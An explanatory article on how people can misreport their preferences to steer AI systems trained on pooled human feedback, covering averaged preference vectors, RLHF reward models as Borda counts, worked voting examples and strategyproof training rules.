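# Strategic misreporting when many people's values are combined for an AI system, and voting rules that use chance to prevent it

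## How many people's values are combined into one AI system

Value aggregation, in AI development, means asking many people how a system should behave and combining their answers into one decision, one written specification or one trained model. The procedure for combining them is called an *aggregation rule*. Under nearly every such rule, someone who knows how the developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. Voting theorists have studied this problem for more than fifty years, and one family of remedies they found leaves part of the outcome to chance. Whether those remedies suit AI systems depends on how people's answers enter the system.

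Voting theory is part of social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective choice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that AI developers need this theory and should use its existing results rather than rediscover them. A company that trains a language model on several people's judgments combines their preferences by some rule. If nobody chose the rule deliberately, it is implicit in the training procedure and usually opaque. Social choice theory already has results on which rules can produce cyclic rankings, which can change the winner when someone adds a near-duplicate option, and which give people a reason to vote dishonestly.

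### Why developers ask many people

Conitzer and colleagues argue that input from a wide range of people makes an AI system fairer, and also better informed, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important. They add that people will more readily accept a system they had a say in. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for training a language model on public input, motivated by the concern that the values models express otherwise tend to reflect a limited part of society.

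OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which the company ran on the view that no one person or organisation should decide ideal AI behaviour for everybody. Participants ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts, and OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The rankings matched the Spec about 80% of the time. The mismatches were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then chose which of the changes suggested by the survey to adopt, and set others aside. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

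*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) addresses how much weight the answers should carry by distinguishing three roles that a *labeler* (a person whose comparisons of AI outputs help train a model) might play. Labelers may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, for example, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Labelers may instead supply evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public whose answers bind the developer because of who gave them.

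Misreporting matters most under the authority role. A developer who wants labelers to reproduce its own judgment can check each one against an answer key and drop those who deviate from it. There is no such key for a representative public, so the developer has to take people's answers more or less at face value, which makes it important that the aggregation rule gives them a reason to answer honestly.

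### What people supply

People can give feedback in a few formats. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural for people to give, informative about their values, and usable in training. In a ranking, a person puts several options in order, as OpenAI's participants did. In a pairwise comparison, a person only picks the better of two options. This is quick, and most training pipelines use it.

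The third format is a *preference vector*, a list of numbers that measure how much a person cares about each feature of an outcome. Suppose a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, and the only features are the numbers of pedestrians and passengers spared. Someone with the vector (1, 0.5) cares twice as much about a pedestrian as about a passenger. For this person, an outcome that spares two pedestrians scores 2 × 1 = 2 and one that spares three passengers scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so they prefer the first. Hardly anyone could write down their own vector, so researchers infer it from pairwise comparisons.

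### Averaging preference vectors

The best-known system of this kind used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a car with failed brakes should hit. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people to build a procedure that could choose among any set of outcomes described by the same 23 features as the dilemmas. The features included whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 types of character, from pregnant women to dogs.

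For each person $i$ the procedure fits a vector $\beta_i$. It assumes that the person's liking for an outcome with features $x$ is the weighted sum $\beta_i \cdot x$ plus some bell-curve noise, and it picks the vector that makes that person's actual choices most probable. Then it takes the plain average over all $N$ people,

$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i ,$$

and when a dilemma arises it selects the outcome with the highest $\bar\beta \cdot x$. Averaging in advance has a practical point. A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second, which is not long enough to poll 1.3 million models.

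The paper calls this a voting system. Its main theorem is that once a single average vector represents the population, any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never disadvantages an option for rising in someone's ranking will accept the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues present this as good news, because nobody has to argue about which voting rule to use. It also means that the averaging step settles all disagreements. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) later examined how strategic reporting affects that step.

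Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a points-based vote (the Borda count) among the individual fitted models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This tests the averaging but not the fitted vectors, which are probably rough. The average participant answered about 14 comparisons, and in simulations with ten features, even 30 comparisons per person identified the right winner only 84.3% of the time. The Moral Machine system was a proof of concept, but some of the same researchers later used the approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, to decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered as many as 100 comparisons each, and their fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90%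 accuracy.

### Training a reward model on pooled comparisons

Language models mostly get their values through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it for Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which was better. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give higher scores to the kind of clip people chose, and the system learned to behave in ways that scored well. For a language model, labelers compare two written answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers pool the comparisons from many labelers, fit one reward model to them and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

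The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} .$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form with positive "strengths", $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, where $p_i = e^{r_i}$. The chance that a labeler picks $i$ is $i$'s share of the two outputs' combined strength, so an output three times as strong as the other is picked three times in four. This chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the probability that one beats the other.

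In training, the developer starts with the labelers' choices and uses the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. If labelers preferred $i$ to $j$ in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores, considering that pair alone, is about 1.1. The gap is the same whether all the labelers lean mildly towards $i$ or three quarters of them would always choose $i$ and the rest never would. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume everyone's answers are noisy reflections of one true reward function, which a divided population does not have.

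### Misreporting, and what it is not

To *misreport* is to state false preferences to get a better result for oneself. For example, three people share an office and set the thermostat to the average of the temperatures they ask for. Their true ideals are 18, 22 and 23 degrees, which average to 21. If the first person asks for 9 degrees instead of 18, the average falls to 18, her ideal. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example from AI training. An evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and expects two others to give it 6, can enter a 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4.

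A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting alone, whatever the others report. If the office sets the thermostat to the median (the middle request), it goes to 22. The colleague who wants 18 can't lower it by requesting an even lower temperature, and requesting more than 22 could only move it further from her ideal. None of the three can do better than tell the truth, provided each just wants the setting as close as possible to their own ideal. This is unusually easy to achieve because temperatures lie on a line. When there are three or more options and no such structure, a theorem from the 1970s shows that almost no rule without an element of chance is strategyproof.

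Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carry the definition over to labelers. Write $\theta_i$ for labeler $i$'s true preferences, $\tilde\theta_i$ for any others they might pretend to have, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's data, $f$ for the training procedure and $u_i$ for how much labeler $i$ likes the resulting model. Training is strategyproof if, for every labeler and every pretence,

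$$\mathbb{E}\,[u_i(f(\theta_i, D_{-i}))] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[u_i(f(\tilde\theta_i, D_{-i}))] .$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance, so "better" means better on average by the labeler's own lights.

A *deterministic rule* always gives the same result for the same reports. If a club elects whoever gets the most votes, recounting the same ballots will give the same treasurer, unless there is a tie. A *lottery* is a set of possible results with a probability attached to each. If a family chooses a holiday by putting seven slips marked "beach" and three marked "mountains" into a hat, the lottery is 70% beach and 30% mountains before anyone draws. Language models already use chance, since they pick their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Conitzer and colleagues add that a rule can return a lottery even when people have submitted only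 ordinary rankings.

Awkward answers also get into a dataset for several other reasons, which call for different treatment. One is honest disagreement, which is the reason for asking many people. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and Coyne argues that when labelers represent a public, high agreement among them is the wrong test of quality.

Careless labeling differs from strategic misreporting because its errors are random and largely cancel out over a large enough sample. A person's misreports all push in the direction that person wants, so they don't cancel out in the same way. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists annotator fatigue separately from strategic annotation. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Kleine Buening and colleagues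 use the Bradley–Terry formula, under which even a truthful labeler sometimes picks the output they like less. They therefore say a labeler is misreporting only if the labeler pretends to have different underlying preferences. Otherwise, going back to correct a slip would look like manipulation.

Sabotage is a different problem from strategic misreporting. Researchers who study corrupted training data assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the samples, and they try to limit the damage. Those who study misreporting assume that people pursue their own ends, and try to design the rule so that honesty serves those ends. A strategyproof rule does not protect against someone who sincerely wants a harmful model, because that person can ask for harm by answering truthfully.

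### An electorate of 100 people

One small example will serve for comparing rules. A hundred people choose among three behaviours for a language model. To give them some content, say a user wants help with a one-sided political speech: under A the model writes it, under B it writes it and adds the main counterarguments, and under C it declines. These are the people's true preferences:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
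|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A has 40 first-choice votes, B has 35 and C has 25, so A wins under *plurality*, which counts only first choices. In head-to-head votes, B beats A by 60 to 40, because the 25 people who like C best prefer B to A. B also beats C by 75 to 25, and A beats C by the same margin. B is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Plurality and choosing the Condorcet winner are both ordinary deterministic rules, but they give different results on the same honest ballots.

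The reward-model route has to represent these majorities with three scores. Suppose labelers drawn evenly from the hundred compare each pair equally often and answer according to their rankings. The two 75–25 results alone would put A and B both about 1.1 above C, but B beats A 60–40, so B should score higher than A. No three scores can match all three results exactly. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.96 and B about 1.25. These scores imply that B beats A 57% of the time, slightly less than the true 60%. B still scores highest, so a language model trained hard on those scores would mostly do B.

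## How misreporting shifts an average of preference vectors

People can shift an average of preference vectors much as the office worker shifted the thermostat, by asking for more than they want. A misreport turns the average towards one side, and a majority can turn it much further than a minority can. Feffer and colleagues worked this out for the averaging step in the Moral Machine system, using the simplest case of disagreement, a population with two groups.

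### The model

The minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, less than half, and the majority makes up the rest. All members of a group have the same true preference vector. Each group reports one vector, true or false, and the developer averages the two reports by group size:

$$\bar\beta = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{maj}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{min}} .$$

Every reported vector must have length 1, so voters choose only its direction. Feffer and colleagues add this limit so that nobody gains influence by submitting very large numbers. Without it, a single voter can move an average anywhere, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) points out. The average is usually shorter than 1, but its length doesn't affect decisions, because doubling all the weights doubles every outcome's score and keeps the outcomes in the same order.

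How often two vectors agree therefore depends only on the angle between them. A vector favours outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ when it points less than 90 degrees away from the difference $x - y$. Feffer and colleagues assume that this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ then give opposite answers in a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of dilemmas (with $\pi$ standing for 180 degrees), so

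$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\pi - \theta}{\pi} .$$

Identical vectors always agree, perpendicular ones agree half the time, and opposite ones never do. Each group wants the angle between its true vector and the average to be as small as possible.

A *disputed case* is a dilemma on which the two groups want different answers. If the groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, half of all dilemmas are disputed. When the average lies between the two vectors, at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, the minority wins a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed cases, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two groups' vectors.

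### When both groups are honest

If the minority is 30% of the population and the groups are 90 degrees apart, we can write the majority's vector as $(1, 0)$ and the minority's as $(0, 1)$. The average is $0.7 \times (1,0) + 0.3 \times (0,1) = (0.7,\,0.3)$. Its angle from the majority's vector is $\arctan(0.3/0.7)$, or about 23 degrees, so the minority wins about 23/90 of the disputed cases, or 26%.

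If the groups are instead 150 degrees apart, the minority's vector becomes $(-0.87,\,0.5)$ and the average is $(0.7 - 0.26,\;0.15) = (0.44,\,0.15)$. The average is only about 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority's share of disputed cases falls to 18.8/150, or about 12.5%.

In both cases the minority gets less than 30%. Feffer and colleagues show that, in general, honest reporting gives the minority less than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows with the disagreement. This happens because only the part of the minority's vector that is perpendicular to the majority's turns the average. The part that points directly against the majority's vector only shortens the average, which doesn't change the result. If the two vectors are exactly opposite, there is no perpendicular part, and the minority never gets its way. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026)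 prove in *The End Justifies the Mean* that this worst case arises for any mix of dilemmas, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about random directions.

### What the majority can do

In the earlier example where the groups are 90 degrees apart, the honest minority contributes $0.3 \times (0,1)$, which turns the average upwards. The majority can cancel this by reporting a vector at an angle $\psi$ below its true one, where $0.7 \sin\psi = 0.3$, so $\psi \approx 25$ degrees. The average is then about $(0.63,\,0)$, exactly in line with the majority's true vector, and the minority's share of disputed cases drops from 26% to zero.

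The majority can do this whatever the minority reports, which is Feffer and colleagues' Lemma 1. Think of each report as an arrow. The minority's weighted arrow has length $\alpha$ and starts at the origin. The majority adds its own arrow, of length $1-\alpha$, to the tip of the minority's and can point it in any direction. The possible averages therefore form a circle of radius $1-\alpha$ around the tip of the minority's arrow. Since $\alpha$ is smaller than $1-\alpha$, the origin is inside that circle, and a line drawn from the origin in any direction must cross it somewhere. The majority draws the line along its true vector and picks the report that puts the average at the crossing point. (With more than two features the circle becomes a sphere, and the argument is the same.)

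A fairer kind of average doesn't remove this power. Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. They prove that, under the same assumption about random directions, it agrees with every group at least in proportion to the group's size. With two groups, it lies at $\alpha\theta$ from the majority's vector. In the 90-degree example that is 27 degrees, and the minority wins exactly 30% of the disputed cases. But the guarantee applies only to the vectors people report. Suppose the majority reports a vector about 39 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority's. The reported vectors are then 129 degrees apart, and the angular mean lies 30% of the way from the majority's report to the minority's, which is 39 degrees and puts it back on the majority's true vector. Feffer and colleagues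 consider other replacements for the average, including medians and using the vector of one person chosen at random.

### What the minority can do

The minority's possible averages also form a circle, but a smaller one. Its radius is $\alpha$, its centre is the tip of the majority's arrow, and the origin is outside it. A line from the origin can therefore touch this circle only if it stays close to the majority's report. The largest angle by which the minority can turn the average away from that report is

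$$\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} ,$$

which is about 25 degrees for a 30% minority. If its true vector lies within this limit, the minority can get exactly what it wants. If not, its best reply is to turn the average the full 25 degrees towards its own vector, which it does by reporting a vector about 115 degrees from the majority's report. That report is at right angles to the average it produces.

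The table gives the results for a 30% minority when the majority stays honest.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas that are disputed | Minority's share of disputed cases, both honest | Minority's share, only the minority misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 85% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 42% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 17% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 15% |

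The minority gains most when the groups nearly agree, because 25 degrees is then most of the angle between them. When the groups are 90 degrees apart, it gains very little. At 150 degrees, it does better by reporting a more moderate vector than its true one, since any part of its report that points directly against the majority is wasted.

### When the misreports settle

Both groups can misreport, and each will adjust to what the other does. The outcome is stable if neither group could do better by changing its own report while the other's stays the same. Game theorists call such an outcome a *Nash equilibrium*, and it is a *pure* one if each group settles on a single report.

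Whenever a stable outcome exists, the average must lie on the majority's true vector, because the majority could otherwise move it there. The minority then wins no disputed cases, however large its share of the population.

Such an outcome can exist only if the minority also has nothing better to report, which means the average is already as far towards the minority's side as the minority can turn it. The minority must therefore report a vector 90 degrees from the majority's true one, and the majority must report a vector about 25 degrees from its own true one, on the opposite side. If the groups' true vectors are 90 degrees apart, the minority is honest and only the majority misreports. At 60 degrees the minority exaggerates its difference from the majority by 30 degrees, and at 120 degrees it understates it by 30. In all three cases, the minority has no influence on the direction of the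 average.

These reports stop being stable when the groups are too far apart, because the minority can turn the average in either direction. Normally the shorter way towards its true vector runs through the gap between the groups. But the majority has moved its report away from the minority, by $\arcsin(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. If this angle and the true angle $\theta$ add up to more than 180 degrees, going round the other way is shorter, and the minority will switch sides. A stable outcome therefore needs

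$$\theta < \pi - \arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} .$$

The limit is about 174 degrees for a 10% minority, so almost any disagreement has a stable outcome. It falls to about 155 degrees ($180 - 25.4$) for a 30% minority and about 125 degrees for a 45% minority.

### When no stable outcome exists

Beyond that limit, each group keeps changing its report in response to the other's. In one example, a 30% minority's true vector is 170 degrees from the majority's. With honest reports, the average is 7 degrees from the majority's true vector. The majority removes this gap by shifting its report 4 degrees away from the minority. The minority then submits a report that turns the average 21 degrees towards its own side, which gives it 12% of the disputed cases. The majority wins these back by shifting its report to 24 degrees from its true vector.

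The shorter way round is now on the far side, so the minority switches its report, and the average swings to 49 degrees from the majority's true vector in the opposite direction. The average now matches the minority's preference on 22% of all dilemmas, up from 6%. It also gives an answer both groups consider wrong in every dilemma on which they agree. These make up only about 6% of the total, and the minority is willing to lose them because it gains more elsewhere. The majority then adjusts its report again, and the cycle continues indefinitely because no pair of reports is stable.

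If a developer averaged reports in this situation, the result would depend on when the collection closed and which group had reported last. Feffer and colleagues analyse only pure equilibria. If the groups could pick their reports at random, a general theorem about games with continuous payoffs guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the AI system's values would still depend on which reports the groups happened to draw.

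### Identical members

Members of real groups have varied views, which reduces the group's weight in the overall average. If their honest vectors point in different directions, the vectors partly cancel and the group's average is shorter than 1, whereas a group whose members all report the same vector keeps its full length. A 30% minority reporting in unison could therefore steer the overall average in any direction if the majority's honest vectors were so scattered that their own average was shorter than about 0.43. The majority's contribution would then be shorter than $0.7 \times 0.43 \approx 0.3$, so the minority's circle would enclose the origin. The majority's advantage thus depends on its members wanting roughly the same thing, or at least reporting as if they did.

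Baharav and colleagues compared five aggregation methods, including the plain average, on three datasets of real people's preferences, including the Moral Machine and food donation data. The fitted vectors were fairly similar within each dataset, and all five methods gave everyone at least a proportional share of agreement. The methods differed sharply only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. The large angles between vectors at which averaging does worst may therefore be uncommon in data like these, though a survey about political content could look quite different. Misreporting also matters less when the angles are small, because a minority that is 30 degrees from the majority can lose every disputed case and still get its way in 83% of dilemmas.

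### Reporting a vector directly

Feffer and colleagues assume that people can answer as many comparisons as they like, which lets them convey any vector they choose. A person can misreport by choosing false weights and answering every comparison according to them. But Moral Machine participants answered only about 14 comparisons each, which is too few to determine any vector precisely, honest or false.

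More answers would remove this obstacle. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) compare two manipulators of a model that many users train together, one who can only supply false data and one who can send false updates directly to the model. The two are equally powerful under certain conditions, mainly that training recovers the preferred model of any user who provides enough honest data. The manipulator who can only supply data can then bring the shared model as close as they like to any target the other could reach.

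Capping the number of answers per person therefore gives some protection, but it also makes honest people's vectors less accurate. In the simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, raising the number of comparisons per person from 30 to 100 improved accuracy in picking the right winner by about eight percentage points, to 92.4%.

The unit-length limit can understate a misreporter's influence, because Noothigattu and colleagues describe no rescaling of the fitted vectors before averaging. In their statistical model the noise has a fixed size, so a long vector means that a person's choices follow their weights very reliably. Someone who applies one crude rule without exception will tend to get a longer vector than someone who hesitates over hard cases, and so will shift the average more. Each person gives so few answers that there is often a vector that matches all of them, and lengthening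 that vector then keeps improving the model's fit. A misreporter in the actual system could therefore gain influence by answering consistently, as well as by changing the direction of their vector.

### Knowing what the other group will report

The majority can place the average exactly on its own vector only if it knows the minority's size and report. A rough guess, which an opinion poll could easily supply, works nearly as well. Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is honest, but the majority wrongly expects it to report a vector at 60 degrees. The majority then shifts its own report by 22 degrees instead of the correct 25. The average ends up less than 4 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins about 4% of the disputed cases, compared with 26% if everyone were honest.

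### Acting without a plan

The model treats each group as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this doesn't require thousands or millions of people to collude. If the outcome were different without collusion, they say, at least one person could do better by changing their report, and a rational person would change it.

This argument works fairly well for the majority's victory. Suppose there are 70 majority members and 30 minority members, the two groups' true vectors are 90 degrees apart, and everyone is honest at first. One majority member acting alone can turn the average just under half a degree toward the majority's true vector by reporting a vector at right angles to the average. If majority members do this one after another, the average reaches their true vector after about 31 have misreported, and the other 39 can stay honest. They don't need an agreement,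 but they do need to see the average as it changes. If all 70 did this at once, the average would overshoot their true vector by about 51 degrees.

The argument works less well for the cases with no stable outcome. At 170 degrees, the minority gains by switching to the far side only if its members switch together. One member who switched alone would turn the average very slightly in the wrong direction. If people act separately, the minority can't threaten to switch as a group, so both sides can stop changing their reports at the point where the majority wins every disputed case, even though the two-player model has no stable outcome at this angle.

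## How a labeler can steer a model trained on comparisons

Most language model developers train one reward model on everyone's comparisons instead of fitting a preference vector to each person, and this too amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained this way ranks outputs by *Borda count*. Labelers can therefore manipulate it as voters manipulate a Borda election, by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

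### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points to each person's first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. An option's points equal the total votes it gets in its head-to-head comparisons. In the electorate of 100 people, A gets 40 votes against B and 75 against C, for a total of 115 points. B gets 60 + 75 = 135 and C gets 25 + 25 = 50, so B wins.

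The Bradley–Terry scores come out in the same order because of how the fitting works. At the best fit, every output $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} \;=\; \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} ,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of labelers who chose $i$ over $j$. The right side is the output's Borda count per labeler, and the left side is the number of wins that the scores predict. The predicted wins rise with $r_i$, so an output that wins more votes must have a higher score. The best-fitting scores for the electorate were about 0.96 for A, 1.25 for B and 0 for C. They predict 43 votes for A against B and 72 against C. Both figures are slightly wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 115.

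The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The option with the highest average value is 1, but it wins only 55% of its comparisons, while an option just below 0.8 wins about 90%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average values.

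Comparisons record which output a labeler prefers but not how strongly. In an example from the same paper, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, although the information matters a great deal to the students who need it. Those students have a good case, but they can't show how much is at stake by labeling honestly. If there are several candidate answers, they could help the answer that mentions the grant by falsely ranking its most popular competitor last.

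### Ranking the rival last

Suppose the 40 people who like A best claim to like B least. Each false ranking moves one point from B to C, so A wins with 115 points to B's 95 and C's 90. Even 21 of them would be enough, because B led A by only 20 points.

In a dataset of pairwise comparisons, these labelers lie only when they compare B with C. They already choose A whenever they see it, so lying in those comparisons would gain them nothing. If each pair comes up equally often, 21 people who misreport make only 7% of all the labels false, which is enough to change the winner.

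If all 40 misreport, the best-fitting scores become about 0.34 for A, 0.07 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 57% of the time, even though 60% of the labels comparing the two still favour B.

Other people can respond with misreports of their own:

| Who misreports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 115 | 135 | 50 | B |
| A's 40 supporters put B last | 115 | 95 | 90 | A |
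| The same, and B's 35 supporters put A last | 80 | 95 | 125 | C |
| A's 40 supporters put B last, and C's 25 supporters put B first | 115 | 120 | 65 | B |

If B's supporters retaliate in kind, the winner is C, which 75 of the 100 people like least. C's supporters, who like A least, can do better by pretending that B is their favourite, which restores the result that honest labels would have given.

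All this assumes the developer trains the model to produce the highest-scoring output. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which training on pooled comparisons instead produces a lottery over labelers' preferences, which removes the incentive to misreport.

### Pretending to have another preference vector

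The Borda result treats every output as a separate candidate. A real reward model scores outputs by features they share, so false answers about a few outputs also change the scores of others. Kleine Buening and colleagues capture this by representing each labeler's preferences as a vector. Each labeler receives a fixed list of comparisons and can misreport by answering all of them according to a false vector. The developer knows who gave which answers, estimates a vector for each labeler, and uses these estimates to choose the model's behaviour.

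The paper's simplest example has two labelers and two options. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and has the vector $(1, 0)$. Labeler 2 cares only about the second and has $(0, 1)$. Option $a$ has features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and option $b$ has $(3/4, 0)$. The developer wants the option with the higher total utility. Labeler 1 reports $(1, -1)$, pretending to dislike the second feature when they are indifferent to it.

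| | Option $a$ | Option $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1's utility as reported | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total as the developer sees it | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The misreport changes the choice from $a$ to $b$. Labeler 1 gains 0.25, labeler 2 loses 0.5, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

This takes only a modest change in labeler 1's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest labeler 1 picks $b$ over $a$ 56% of the time, because the gap in utility is 0.25. With the false vector, the gap is 0.75 and labeler 1 picks $b$ 68% of the time. Labeler 1 also doesn't need to report a longer vector than everyone else's. The vector $(0.6, -0.8)$ has length 1, like labeler 1's true vector, and it also makes $b$ win, by 0.45 to 0.4. The unit-length limit that Feffer and colleagues imposed on reports would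 therefore not prevent this misreporting.

### Which training methods are manipulable

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.3 that two methods for training on diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One is Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises labelers' average utility, using cautious estimates where the data are inconclusive. With enough data, the caution no longer affects the result, and the example above applies directly.

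The other is MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of whichever labeler is worst off. A labeler can exploit this rule by pretending to be the worst off, though exaggerating what they like doesn't help. In an example with the same two options and the same labeler 1, labeler 2 has the vector $(1/2, 1/2)$. Option $a$ is worth 0.5 to each of them. Option $b$ is worth 0.75 to labeler 1 and 0.375 to labeler 2, so the method chooses $a$. If labeler 1 again reports $(1, -1)$, option $a$ appears to be worth 0 to them. The lowest reported utility is then 0 under $a$ and 0.375 under $b$, so the method switches to $b$. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

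Both methods keep each labeler's answers separate, so Proposition 3.3 doesn't cover the usual practice of pooling answers anonymously. The Borda result covers pooled answers, at least when its assumptions hold.

### A feature nobody cares about

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeler can reduce total utility from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero (Proposition 3.4). Other manipulable rules might do little harm if misreporting could only move their results slightly.

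The proof uses three features. No labeler cares about the third, which could be the number of bullet points in an answer. Suppose there are eleven labelers, and the method accepts preference vectors up to length 10. Ten labelers care only about the first feature, with the vector $(1, 0, 0)$. The eleventh cares only about the second, with $(0, 1, 0)$. Option $a$ has features of about $(0.990, 0, 0)$, and option $b$ has about $(0, 0.1, 0.995)$. If everyone reports honestly, $a$ wins with a total of 9.9 against 0.1 for $b$.

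The eleventh labeler gets nothing from $a$ and 0.1 from $b$, so they prefer $b$. They report $(0, 0, 10)$, as if they cared very strongly about bullet points and nothing else. Option $b$ now appears to be worth 9.95, just ahead of $a$'s 9.9, and the method selects it. The other ten labelers lose 0.99 each, while the eleventh gains 0.1. In the general version of the proof, the manipulator's gain can be arbitrarily small while the loss to the others stays close to the maximum.

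Inflating the weight on the second feature, the one the eleventh labeler really wants, would not have worked because option $b$ contains so little of it that even a weight of 10 adds only 1 to the total. Inflating the weight on the useless feature works because $b$ contains a lot of it and no other labeler's report offsets the inflated weight.

Unlike the two-labeler example, this one depends on the length of the false report, which is ten times that of anyone's honest vector. The extra length corresponds to more consistent answers. An honest member of the ten picks $a$ over $b$ about 73% of the time, while the manipulator picks $b$ almost every time. If the developer rescaled every vector to length 1, the false report would add less than 1 to $b$'s total and $a$ would win.

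### How far the proofs reach

These are theoretical worst-case results. They assume that there are enough comparisons to recover every labeler's reported vector exactly, and that the manipulator knows the rule and roughly what the others will report. They show that the methods don't guarantee protection against misreporting, but they don't measure how much a labeler could gain by misreporting in the training of any deployed model.

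*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research on auctions run by neural networks, which offers one way to measure the incentive to misreport. A program searches for the false bid that would profit a bidder most, and researchers record the gain, called *regret*. If the search misses the most profitable false bid, the test understates regret. Some auctions that looked nearly strategyproof in training turned out to be manipulable once researchers searched harder. A developer who simulated strategic labelers would face the same difficulty, since the number of possible false vectors is unlimited.

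Some evidence shows that people in similar roles misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied in screening questions to get better-paid work. It also mentions weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. These people wanted pay or influence rather than an AI system that shared their values.

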